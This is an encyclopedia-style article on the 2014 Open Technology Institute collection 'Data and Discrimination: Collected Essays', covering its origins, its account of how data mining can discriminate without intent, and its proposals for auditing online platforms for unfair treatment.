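# "Data and Discrimination: Collected Essays" (Open Technology Institute, 2014)

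## How the collection came about and what it contains

*Data and Discrimination: Collected Essays* contains short essays on how collecting and analysing personal data can disadvantage groups of people. The Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy programme of the Washington think tank New America, published it in 2014. Seeta Peña Gangadharan edited it with Virginia Eubanks and Solon Barocas. According to Eubanks's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), the essays cover health, public utilities, public services and retail.

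Gangadharan was a senior research fellow at OTI, where she worked on digital inclusion, privacy and big data (Platform.coop, *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*). Eubanks taught women's, gender and sexuality studies at the University at Albany. Her book *Digital Dead End* (2011) drew on four years of research with women around Albany who were struggling to meet their basic needs. In 2014 she was writing journalism about technology and poverty. That April, in an article for The American Prospect, she quoted Gangadharan, who was already using the phrase "data-based discrimination" for practices that drain resources from working families and communities of colour and let disadvantage build up. Eubanks joined New America as a fellow that September.

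Barocas worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Commentators were already accusing data mining of many kinds of discrimination, and *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* sorted these accusations by the mechanism behind each and the principle that seemed to be violated. Barocas was also drafting *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. The draft circulated widely enough for Grimmelmann (2014) to review it in *Discrimination by Database* in November 2014.

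### The terms

"Big data" was the 2010s name for very large collections of records about people and the methods for finding patterns in them. A supermarket chain's records of every purchase made on millions of loyalty cards are one example. The term had no precise definition. At a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, a moderator opened one panel by asking whether velocity, variety and volume made such data unusual, or whether something else did.

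Data mining is automatically searching past records for statistical patterns and using them to classify or predict new cases. Much of it is now called machine learning. For example, a bank's program might go through a hundred thousand old loans, find which facts about the borrowers were associated with default, and score new applicants on those facts. No one at the bank has to write a rule about who is a bad risk, because the program derives it from the old loans.

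The other terms come from law. A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. For employment in the United States, the core protected characteristics are race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, as listed in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer may reject an applicant for a driving job for having no licence, but not for being Catholic.

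Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a letting agent tells Black callers that a flat is taken and then shows it to white callers. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. For example, if a warehouse hires only people over five foot ten for work in which height makes no difference, it excludes most women, even though the rule applies to both sexes.

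Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, divides each doctrine in two. Disparate treatment can be formal, where the rule itself uses the characteristic, or intentional, where someone means to disadvantage the group by any means. Disparate impact can be unjustified, where the employer has no good reason for the rule, or avoidable, where a less harmful rule would have worked as well. Data mining is hard to fit into this scheme because the bank's program has no motives for a court to examine, and the loan records may have no column for race.

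### From the Civil Rights Principles to the White House report

In February 2014 a group of American civil rights and media organisations endorsed a one-page statement, *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. OTI was one of the fourteen signatories, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of rights groups. They began by granting that new technology should bring safety and opportunity to everyone, and that new kinds of data are essential for documenting inequality. Then they set out five aims:

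1. *Stop High-Tech Profiling.* Tools that can assemble detailed information about any person or group need clear limits and robust audits.
2. *Ensure Fairness in Automated Decisions.* Computerised decisions about jobs, health, education and lending must work fairly for all communities, and their effect on real people is the test. Systems blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them, so independent review may be necessary.
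3. *Preserve Constitutional Principles.* Warrants and other independent oversight of the police matter especially to minorities, who often face more scrutiny than others, and government databases must not undermine privacy or freedom of association.
4. *Enhance Individual Control of Personal Information.* People should have meaningful control over what companies gather about them and what the companies do with it. Government should need a judge's approval to obtain information that is not public.
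5. *Protect People from Inaccurate Data.* Everyone should be able to see, and to correct, the data behind important decisions about them.

The second aim is closest to the collection's subject. Most of the requirements in the other four would have been familiar to privacy campaigners of the period. A lender could meet all of those requirements, keeping accurate files and getting its customers' consent, while its scoring program continued to reject applicants from the same neighbourhoods as before.

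The Obama administration was conducting its own review of big data that spring. As part of it, Data & Society, a New York research institute founded by the technology scholar danah boyd, held a conference in March. Much of the discussion there was about inequity, unintended consequences and discrimination, according to Data & Society's *Data & Fairness*. The White House published the results of the review on 1 May as *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*. The report warned that big data could do harm beyond the loss of privacy, because automated decisions could encode discrimination, even inadvertently, through the way the technology was structured. The civil rights groups now had a federal warning about unintended discrimination, which their successors still cite. Upturn's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*,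 a filing with an agency that had helped to draft the report, puts the finding on inadvertent discrimination first in a list of federal warnings.

### The Seattle preconference

Gangadharan had meanwhile been preparing an academic meeting. On 16 January, before the civil rights groups endorsed their principles, she sent scholars a call for papers for "Data and Discrimination: Converting Critical Concerns into Productive Inquiry", a one-day preconference before the annual meeting of the International Communication Association (ICA). The preconference took place in a Seattle hotel on 22 May, three weeks after the White House report.

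In the call, *ICA Preconference CFP*, Gangadharan (2014) observed that critics kept pointing to how much data companies and governments collected. She asked about the analysis, storage, transmission and sharing of those data as well, and about what counts as harm at each stage. She deliberately defined "discrimination" broadly. It could be technical, as in the parameters an algorithm uses to pick out patterns; political, as when officials collect too little data on some population and then distribute resources without it; or social and economic, as when firms study people's online behaviour and aim particular products at them. Only some of this would count as discrimination before a US court. Sorting records by a parameter is not wrong in itself, so the broad definition left contributors to work out when discrimination becomes wrong.

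She asked for papers on five groups of questions:

- What is data-based discrimination, who or what discriminates, against whom and why, and which stage of handling data matters most to the outcome?
- When do data distort or harm more than they help, and do open data initiatives, in which public bodies release their records for anyone to use, play a part?
- How should scholars think about error and noise? Might deliberately obscuring one's data be liberating, and what did data-driven discrimination look like before computers?
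- What mechanisms, regulatory or otherwise, could solve these problems?
- When does being left out of data collection amount to social, economic and political exclusion?

The last question differs from the usual privacy complaint about having too much data on file, since a person can also suffer from having too little.

An article that Slate (2014) ran in June, co-written by an OTI staff member, probably reports some of what the speakers said. It describes "a recent Open Technology Institute conference" without mentioning Seattle, but the month and subjects match. One subject was welfare. In the 1970s American policymakers began to argue that they could cut poverty by getting people off the welfare rolls, and government computerised its case files partly to track who was eligible. The later systems became very efficient at removing people, whether or not those people could yet support themselves.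 The goal of a smaller caseload predated the software, which partly answers the question about discrimination before computers.

When a transit agency releases its timetables as open data, programmers can build apps that tell passengers when the next bus is due. Poorer localities often cannot afford to produce or share such data, so the apps leave out their neighbourhoods and do not direct anyone there. Police in the United States can take a DNA sample on arrest. The sample identifies the arrested person much as a fingerprint does, but it also links that person to parents, cousins and descendants who were never arrested. A more speculative worry concerns household appliances that report to an electricity company. Someone might sell the information to firms that market predatory products to people on low incomes, or use it to set the terms of a tenancy. The article gives no example of this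 happening.

The writers looked mainly to research for remedies. They wanted social scientists and computer scientists to work together, and they wanted access to datasets that computer fraud law, intellectual property and trade secrets kept closed. They also suggested that volunteers who were alike in all but one trait could compare how automated systems treated them.

### The summer and autumn of 2014

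The editors and several contributors continued to take part in the public debate after Seattle. In August, Gangadharan, boyd and Barocas sent the FTC a joint comment for its inquiry into whether big data was a tool for inclusion or exclusion. That month, Gangadharan also wrote a piece for a *New York Times* debate on big data and inequality, and Barocas and Selbst co-wrote another. Data & Society's bibliography, *Literature*, lists all three pieces.

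The debate still lacked cases that a non-specialist could grasp. In September, Robinson + Yu, the consulting firm of David Robinson and Harlan Yu that later became Upturn, supplied some in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (2014). The Leadership Conference's announcement, *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014), listed subjects including car insurers' hidden bias against low-income drivers, data brokers who target vulnerable communities, and hiring algorithms that put jobs out of applicants' reach. It also listed the disparate impact on the foreign-born of E-Verify, the federal system employers use to check that a new worker may legally work. The list also included the census, as an example of data serving civic welfare, and body-worn cameras, as a matter of police accountability. The Nation's *Minority Report* discussed the part on hiring,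 where Robinson and Yu had warned that an employer can often observe or infer a person's race, religion or sexual preference from what is online.

On 30 October New America, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference held the first Data & Civil Rights Conference. The ACLU and Upturn were among the partners, and the Ford Foundation was the main backer. The organisers prepared short research primers on criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing, and a seventh on the technology. Gangadharan and boyd contributed to all seven, and Barocas to the seventh. In the *Data & Civil Rights* health primer, Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues (2014) explained that privacy law covers medical records, but others can infer an illness from purchases, phone call patterns, a fitness app or a browsing history.

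### The essays

The collection grew out of the Seattle meeting. In her list of publications, Eubanks traces the volume to the ICA session that Gangadharan organised. The two also share a title, and the meeting's programme includes *Auditing Algorithms*, in which Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) presented the research that became the collection's essay on audits. The call for papers lists Gangadharan as the only organiser.

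Her introduction, "Data-Based Discrimination", fills pages 2 to 4. "An Algorithm Audit", by Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton, Karrie Karahalios and Cedric Langbort, is about testing online platforms from outside to find out whether they treat people unfairly. Barocas's "Putting Data to Work" is about how data mining can disadvantage people without anyone intending it. In "The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination", boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick consider how systems judge people by their connections to others. Their essay ends on page 57, so the volume is closer in length to a long pamphlet than to an academic book.

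Eubanks's essay, "Big Data and Human Rights", refers to human rather than civil rights, as she had in earlier work. From 2009 to 2011, she ran a project near Albany to collect testimony from people whose basic needs went unmet, and she called their experiences economic human rights abuses.

Timothy Libert, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, also contributed, according to his list of white papers in *Timothy Libert*. In those years he studied the tracking of people who look up illnesses online. The *Slate* article explains how this works. A page about HIV typically includes other companies' icons, cookies or advertisements. To load them, the visitor's browser must contact those companies' servers, and the request ordinarily carries the address of the page, which may contain the name of the disease. The company behind an icon thus learns what the visitor was reading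 about, even though the visitor never chose to deal with that company. Libert published measurements of this traffic in medical and computing journals the following year.

Eubanks also names Joseph Turow, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, as a contributor. He studied how marketers profile and sort consumers, and his work is probably behind the volume's material on retail. In the autumn he sat with boyd and Robinson on the FTC workshop panel that began by asking what big data was.

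The volume is usually cited as *Collected Essays*, but Eubanks lists it as *Selected Essays*. In a chapter on datafication and discrimination, Leurs and Shepherd call it OTI's series of primers, which better describes the papers Gangadharan and her colleagues wrote for the October conference.

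## How data analysis can discriminate without intent

The collection uses "data-based discrimination" to mean unfair disadvantage that arises when someone collects, stores, shares or analyses data about people. The disadvantage need not be intended or involve a protected characteristic. This definition covers the technical, political and economic senses of discrimination in Gangadharan's call for papers. In the technical sense, to discriminate is only to tell cases apart.

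Discrimination in the economic sense concerns what firms offer to whom. Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, cite a US Senate committee's finding that data brokers sorted poor consumers into marketing segments with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Fragile Families". Such lists help sellers of payday loans find people short of money. A shop that advertises nappies to new parents uses the same technique and harms no one, so the technique does not by itself make an offer unfair. Bui, McIlwain and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Algorithmic discrimination* that targeted advertising is built to discriminate, because it finds patterns in past racial trends and then shows opportunities to some communities and not to others.

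### People the records miss

The political sense concerns people about whom too little data is collected. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, illustrated what such people stand to lose by describing two imaginary people. One is a thirty-year-old office worker in Manhattan who has a smartphone, several social media accounts, shop loyalty cards and a toll transponder on her windscreen. To produce much less data, she would have to reorganise her daily life and leave New York. The other lives two hours away in Camden, New Jersey. He works part-time in a restaurant for cash, has no phone, computer or car, pays cash on the bus and goes online only at the library.

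A retail chain that studies purchases to decide where to open will learn almost nothing about the man in Camden, though it will learn a great deal about the woman in Manhattan. If it stays out of his neighbourhood, he loses possible jobs as well as shops. A government that forecasts housing or transport needs from similar data may overlook him too. Lerman pointed out that only random errors wash out in a large enough dataset, whereas enthusiasts for big data had claimed this of errors in general. The chain would still learn nothing about the man in Camden from a million more records of people like the Manhattan woman.

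Lerman proposed a legal principle of "data antisubordination" that would require public bodies to consider how their use of data affects people who leave few records. Requiring equal collection from every group would be a poor alternative, because collectors might have to find out each person's race and class before recording anything else, which would invade privacy twice.

The contrast is a thought experiment, and it probably overstates how little data exists on a poor man. He may be missing from retailers' files, but if he has ever claimed welfare, he is in the government's files and can be over-recorded in the data investigators use. Madden and colleagues describe how welfare offices match applicants' details across public and commercial databases and exchange records with the police. Many of the entries are outdated or wrong, and thousands of people have been refused benefits they were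 entitled to.

### When sorting people becomes wrongful

Barocas's essay in the collection, "Putting Data to Work", is one of several related pieces he wrote in 2014 and 2015, and this account comes from the others. In *Big Data*, his slides for the September 2014 FTC workshop, he started from the technical sense of discrimination and stated that data mining is by definition always statistical discrimination. Its purpose is to give a rational basis for distinguishing between individuals, and it does so by attributing to each person the qualities of people who look statistically similar. A loan applicant may never have missed a payment and still get a low score for resembling people who did. Since all data mining discriminates in this sense, a critic has to explain what makes a particular case wrong.

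In his 2014 paper on the discourse of discrimination, Barocas showed that critics gave incompatible accounts of what is wrong with such inferences. David Vladeck, a former FTC official, imagined someone who spends a few hours reading about deep fat fryers online. The person might be choosing a gift, but a data miner could infer an unhealthy diet, and the inference could reach a health insurer. Vladeck objected to the mistake. Julie Brill, an FTC commissioner, also worried about firms using correct health or financial information to treat people differently. On Barocas's reading, she would object even if the person did have an unhealthy diet.

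The conference organiser Alistair Croll gave a reason to object to accurate predictions. Insurance and welfare work partly because nobody knows who will need them, and people who know they are low risks become less willing to share the costs. Croll also feared that lenders might guess applicants' race from their taste in music and refuse them loans, which would be ordinary prejudice using a new method.

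Barocas concluded that commentators were switching between two ideas of fairness. Procedural fairness requires decisions free of prejudice and error. Distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what, so a procedure can be unfair in this sense even if it contains no mistakes. The two problems need different remedies. An insurer could satisfy Vladeck by gathering better data about the person reading about fryers, but better data is what troubled Croll.

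### Where the disadvantage comes from

Barocas and Selbst then worked out how unequal results arise at each stage of data mining. They set out the mechanisms in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* and in evidence to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law.

**Choosing what to predict.** No program can search for "good" employees until someone has defined "good" as a measurable quantity. Sales per hour, a supervisor's rating and length of service are all possible measures, and each can favour a different group. For instance, an employer who counts unbroken years of service will tend to score women lower than one who counts sales, because women more often take time out to care for children. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, noted that many definitions may serve the business equally well, so an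 employer can compare their likely effects before choosing one.

**Learning from biased decisions.** Data mining learns from past cases that have already been labelled, and the labels may reflect prejudice. In a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, James Grimmelmann describes a program that St George's Hospital built to imitate its staff's assessments of medical school applicants. The program agreed with the staff 90 to 95 per cent of the time. But the staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, so high agreement meant that the program was closely copying biased decisions.

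Data analysis can discriminate even when the records don't include sex or race. If an employer has always turned down graduates of women's colleges, a program can derive a rule that counts those colleges against an applicant. Even honest, accurate appraisals can mislead, because people may do worse work when they face discrimination in a hostile workplace.

The bias can also come from people using the system now. LinkedIn's "Talent Match" tool picked 24 of 60 million profiles for each new job advertisement. *Networked Employment Discrimination*, a 2014 working paper by Alex Rosenblat, Tamara Kneese and danah boyd, discusses Barocas and Selbst's concern that such a tool may respond to which candidates employers click on. It could then pass one employer's preferences on to the next.

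**Unrepresentative records.** Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes. The researcher Kate Crawford warned that poorer districts had fewer smartphones and would therefore send fewer reports. If the city relied on those reports, it would repair fewer roads there, even though no one intended harm. This was a prediction, and Barocas cited no count of neglected potholes.

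Skewed records can also perpetuate themselves. A company that rejects most applicants from some group never finds out how they would have performed. Police who patrol one area heavily will record a larger share of the crime there than elsewhere, and a program trained on those records will send them back to the same area.

Data analysis can discriminate when it relies on too few facts about each person. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which is a poor guide to many job skills. Members of some protected groups attend famous universities less often, so employers overlook able candidates from these groups more often, even if every record is correct. More detailed information would reduce the errors, but it costs money, while the name of a university is free. Barocas asked whether that expense could justify making more mistakes about a minority than about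 everyone else.

**Proxies.** The recruitment software company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would leave. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can also indicate race. Evolv knew this and dropped the measure, but other companies kept it. Removing race from a dataset does not prevent discrimination if the remaining columns carry the same information, a problem Barocas called "redundant encodings". Grimmelmann suggested, not quite seriously, that birth year, car colour and favourite brand of potato chip might together reveal national origin.

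Proxies are the hardest of these problems because the data and the prediction may both be sound. Better data will only measure the existing inequality more exactly. Barocas and Selbst also noted that there is no obvious point at which a useful fact becomes too closely correlated with race to use. Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and other computer scientists (2014) proposed a way to measure the risk of discrimination without seeing inside the algorithm, by testing how well the other facts in the dataset predict the protected characteristic. If they predict it poorly, an algorithm that uses only those facts can't distinguish well between the groups. The test cannot determine how relevant a fact must be to the job to justify its use.

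Organisations often delete race and sex from their data, hoping to prevent bias. Williams, Brooks and Shmargad (2018), in *How Algorithms Discriminate Based on Data They Lack*, argue that deletion can make matters worse by making the bias harder to detect.

A prejudiced employer could also use any of these mechanisms deliberately to hide discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst called masking. They worried about this less than about unintentional bias, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that such an employer has little reason to disguise it elaborately.

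### A worked example

Suppose an employer finds that staff who live near the office stay in their jobs longer, and decides to consider only applicants who live within five miles. Of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, 60 from group A and 30 from group B live close enough. The selection rates are 60 and 30 per cent, so the selection ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.5.

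Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would need 48 qualifying applicants to reach 0.8. The employer's ratio is far lower, although nobody recorded anyone's race.

The ratio shows that the rule excludes a much larger share of one group than of the other, but not that the employer intended this or that the rule is unlawful. It also doesn't reflect how many people applied. If six of ten applicants pass in one group and three of ten in the other, the ratio is also 0.5, but an employer who drew nine of those twenty names at random would get a gap at least that wide about 37 times in 100. With a hundred applicants in each group and the same pass rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten thousand draws.

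The ratio also doesn't measure how well the rule works. Suppose that, in both groups, 70 per cent of people who live nearby would stay at least a year, compared with 50 per cent of those who live further away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Live within five miles | 60 | 30 |
| Would stay a year | 62 | 56 |
| Would stay, and live within five miles | 42 | 21 |
| Would stay, but live too far away | 20 | 35 |

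The groups differ little in how likely they are to stay, which is what the employer cares about. If the employer could foresee who would stay and chose exactly those people, the ratio would be 56 to 62, or 0.9, well above the guideline. Distance does predict who will stay, but only roughly, and selecting by distance turns a small difference between the groups into a large one. The employer rejects about a third of the group A applicants who would have stayed, and almost two-thirds of those in group B.

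### Why the law may excuse an accurate model

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act governs discrimination in employment. In a disparate impact case under it, the plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The ratio of 0.5 would help show this. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would serve the same purpose.

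The employer in the example has a good chance of succeeding at the second step. It would argue that staying a year matters to the job because replacing staff is expensive, and it would cite the figures of 70 and 50 per cent. The Guidelines accept evidence that a selection method predicts, or is significantly correlated with, important elements of job performance. Courts differed over how strictly to read "necessity", but they did not require a predictive test to be perfect. Since data mining exists to find such correlations, Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless its use". That holds even where the correlation reflects past prejudice or other people's discrimination.

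In their testimony they divided the problem models into those that are "too good" and those that are "not good enough". A model is too good when its proxies lead it to reproduce an unequal world accurately, and disparate impact doctrine has no clear answer to that. A model built on biased or patchy records is not good enough. In theory the law can deal with it, because repairing the model is the obvious alternative practice, but a plaintiff may be unable to show what went wrong. A model trained on biased appraisals will also pass tests that use the same appraisals. Many employers buy their software and cannot alter it, so it is hard to say that they refused to repair it.

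Courts could insist that a test be a true minimum requirement for the job. Barocas and Selbst thought this would nearly end data mining in hiring, which they did not want because careful use might reduce the bias of human recruiters. They asked the EEOC to gain more technical expertise. They also observed that data mining treats working conditions as fixed, although an employer could change them. The employer in the example might find that distance mattered less if shifts began after the first buses arrived.

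Correcting the results by group raises a dispute about the purpose of discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law exists to stop decisions from depending on race or sex at all, so an adjustment by race is itself suspect. The law may require that adjustment on the antisubordination view, which holds that its purpose is to stop practices that keep some groups beneath others. Barocas and Selbst did not think computer science could settle the dispute.

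Some legal scholars thought existing law could do more. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argued that Title VII directly prohibits "classification bias", Kim's term for sorting schemes that worsen the disadvantage of protected groups. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, written as the judgment of an imaginary court, is about models that predict a legitimate goal but still have a disparate impact. It is slightly more hopeful than Barocas and Selbst were about how the law can deal with such models.

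### Judging people by their connections

All of these mechanisms use facts about the applicant. "The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination", by boyd, Levy and Marwick, considers facts about other people. This account of its argument relies on the summary in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, which Levy and Marwick co-wrote. Social media data are valuable partly because they show whom a person knows and resembles. A lender could rate a woman as a worse risk because her friends have defaulted, or because strangers with similar habits have. Correcting her own file would not help her in either case. No rule comparable to the laws against race and sex discrimination protects her from decisions based on her acquaintances.

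Hiring through contacts is a good test of the argument because it is ordinary. According to Kneese's working paper, Google asked job candidates to list everyone they knew at the company, presumably because it expected people with similar networks to fit in. Candidates who knew nobody there could lose out, and the paper warned that this might have a disparate impact on marginalised communities. It also acknowledged that little was known about how employers used such information.

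Disparate impact law could reach some of these cases. A firm might interview only people who know a current employee. If 40 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 100 Black applicants do, the ratio of Black to white interview rates is 0.25. The plaintiffs would not need to show that the law protects friendships, because knowing an employee is a proxy for race here, much as distance was. If the firm's records showed that recruits with friends on the staff stay longer, it would have the same defence as the employer with the five-mile rule.

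The law offers much less to someone whose lack of contacts isn't tied to a protected trait such as race. A white man from a poor town may know no one at the firm because nobody he grew up with works in an office. Lerman points out that the poor are not a protected class under US equal protection doctrine, and Title VII does not list poverty either. So the gap in the law that boyd, Levy and Marwick identified is real, but narrower where social networks are racially segregated.

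Levy and Marwick examined class further in an article with Madden and Gilman, which draws on a survey of 3,000 American adults in late 2015. Among social media users with household incomes under $20,000, 65 per cent had used privacy settings to limit who could see their posts, compared with 79 per cent of those with higher incomes. Poorer users may therefore reveal more to anyone who wants to assess them. The survey measured exposure but could not show how many people had lost a job or a loan because of it. Madden and colleagues added that staying off such platforms is not a realistic way to avoid this when schools, employers and social services expect people to be online.

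In the journal *Daedalus*, boyd (2023) returned to networks, borrowing the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea of "network-making power", the power to program networks according to one's own interests and values. boyd argued that machine learning systems get their power from network-making as much as from the authority people give them. This goes further than the worry about friends and contacts. A system that scores a borrower by the conduct of similar strangers puts her in a group whose members have never met and do not know the group exists, so it is difficult for them to notice a shared grievance.

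## Testing online platforms for discrimination

"An Algorithm Audit", by Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Langbort, explains how someone outside a company can sometimes detect unfair treatment that the people affected cannot see. The essay is only five pages long (6 to 10). The cases, designs and legal arguments below come from a much longer paper that the same four presented at the Seattle preconference. Reading lists such as UC San Diego's *Auditing Algorithms Lab* (2021) pair the two.

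### An airline that ranked its own flights first

American Airlines launched a computerised booking system, SABRE, in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. American's staff noticed that people tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one for them, so the staff picked ranking criteria that favoured American's flights, a practice they called "screen science". Agents and competitors saw that the top result was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and federal authorities opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having built the system.

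In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, required each booking system to tell anyone who asked what criteria it used to order flights and how much weight it gave each one. Sandvig and colleagues cite the rule as 15 CFR 255.4, but it belonged to title 14 of the federal code, which covers aviation, as the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) confirms. That document repealed most of the booking rules immediately, and the rest had ended by 31 July 2004. The department had decided that changes in the industry made the rules unnecessary, according to its *Display of Joint Operations in Carrier-Owned Computer Reservations Systems Regulations* (2006).

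The disclosure rule had therefore been out of force for almost ten years when the four researchers presented their paper. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) cited the airline rules again as a precedent for regulating algorithms. The precedent is limited because the regulators already knew what American Airlines was doing.

Travel agents could also see the other flights further down the screen, but when a website doesn't show a woman a job advertisement, she has nothing to compare her screen with. Even if she suspects discrimination, a single test proves little on a site that personalises its pages.

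A harmful pattern need not be illegal or intended. In 2012 some women on YouTube found that they could gain viewers and advertising income by marking their videos as responses to popular ones, often about news and politics, and using pictures of their cleavage as thumbnails. If YouTube's recommendations followed these labels, the site would regularly recommend such videos to people interested in politics. Sandvig and colleagues thought this could discourage political participation, though they acknowledged that nobody had studied it. A single recommendation of this kind could have many causes, so a researcher would need to examine a large number of recommendations.

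### Borrowing from studies of landlords and employers

Social scientists already had a method for detecting discrimination that no single victim could prove. In an audit study, researchers send landlords or employers applicants who differ only in one trait, such as race, and compare the responses. Economists at the US housing department developed the method in the 1970s to measure discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it further back, to civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s that had no civil rights statute to invoke and hoped the facts would persuade people.

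Early auditors sent trained testers in person. But two testers always differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Later researchers preferred to send fictitious letters and résumés, which they could control completely. In the best-known study of this kind, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback about one time in ten, and those with Black-sounding names about one time in fifteen. (Vecchione and colleagues describe the Black applicants as 50 per cent less likely to hear back. They were about a third less likely; the white applicants were 50 per cent more likely.) Because the researchers assigned the names at random, nothing else about the résumés could explain so large a gap.

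Such studies break the usual rules of research ethics by wasting honest employers' time and involving people without their consent. Scholars have tolerated this because the evidence is so important. Sandvig and colleagues describe a study that lacked this justification. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University who was studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that they had given him food poisoning, and two dozen owners sued.

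A test of a website may also focus on a single company, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. Google's share of searches was as high as 98 per cent in some countries, so a study of search engines there is in effect a study of Google. "An Algorithm Audit" predicted that companies would fight back against such tests, and that those guilty of discrimination would fight hardest.

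### Five ways to audit an algorithm

In a code audit, researchers obtain and examine a platform's code. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers and fraudsters. Reddit, the discussion site, published most of its code but kept back the part that protected its voting system from abuse. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed letting trusted experts inspect such code in confidence. That would solve the secrecy problem, but the essay questions whether inspection would reveal much.

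Reading a program's code may not reveal discrimination, because no programmer writes a line telling the computer to discriminate if the user isn't white. A formula with dozens of variables is hard to interpret until someone puts real values into it, and the discrimination may arise only when a particular program processes particular data. If a proxy such as distance from the office causes the discrimination, the code looks harmless. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one part of Reddit's published code did, and some of them eventually ran data through it to find out.

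Code can still be useful if researchers can run it. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) describes a code audit of New York City's software for analysing DNA from crime scenes. A supposedly minor change had made the program discard substantial amounts of data, and its results became less accurate.

In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what a site has shown them, or ask them to share their searches and results. The researchers do nothing to the site, so they run little legal risk. They can show that poorer users, for example, get worse results, but without random assignment they can't show why. They also need enough users from each group, and many people won't discuss their health or income. People also misremember, and on some survey questions what they report differs from what they did as much as half the time. Software that automatically saves the pages avoids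 this error.

In a scraping audit, a program sends a site large numbers of requests and records the responses. A journalist at The Atlantic scraped Netflix this way and counted 76,897 categories of film, including "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". Scraping is good for describing a site's public content, but, as in the user audit, nothing is randomized, so causes are hard to establish.

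Scraping was also legally dangerous. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) made it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors could argue that a website's terms of service determined what was authorised. Those terms usually forbid automated downloading. The paper cited Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years in prison over the collection of customer data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court had overturned his conviction a month before the Seattle meeting, but only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. A lawyer had told one of the paper's four authors that scraping for research was almost certainly illegal.

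The sock puppet audit is closest to the résumé studies. Researchers write programs that pose as users and vary one trait at random, which lets them test whether that trait causes different treatment. They can give the fake users traits that real people are reluctant to discuss, such as being HIV-positive. But they are deceiving the company and feeding false data into its system, which the company could call harmful. Enough fake users might also alter the behaviour that the researchers want to measure.

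A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people. Researchers might pay several thousand workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run the same searches from different places and save the results. The essay prefers this design because it could produce far more tests than a handful of research assistants, and because it considers a real person using a site by hand unlikely to violate the CFAA or the terms of service. It admits that it seems absurd for the law to allow hiring a person to act like a computer program while forbidding the program.

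Cost was the main drawback, so they also imagined audits by volunteers. Customers of Priceline, a travel site where people bid for hotel rooms, were already sharing their bids on a forum, and had come to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false. Social Science Space reported that Karahalios's team had begun with small pilot tests on Facebook. Whether paid or unpaid, real people have their own browsing histories, which also affect what a personalised site shows them. If they pretend to be someone else, they put false data into the system, as sock puppets do.

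None of the five designs was both safe and sufficient under the law at the time. The proposed remedy was "regulation toward auditability", which meant exceptions to the CFAA for research in the public interest, and money for an independent body to test important platforms routinely.

### What a six-point gap would show

Suppose researchers set up 2,000 profiles on a social network, identical except that they pick 1,000 at random to be men and make the others women. The network shows an advertisement for an engineering job to 300 of the men and 240 of the women, or 30 and 24 per cent. The gap is 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

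√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. If the network treated men and women identically, a gap this wide in either direction would turn up about once in 400 such audits. With 100 profiles in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −6 to 18, and the researchers could conclude very little. This is why the authors thought a few hired testers would not be enough.

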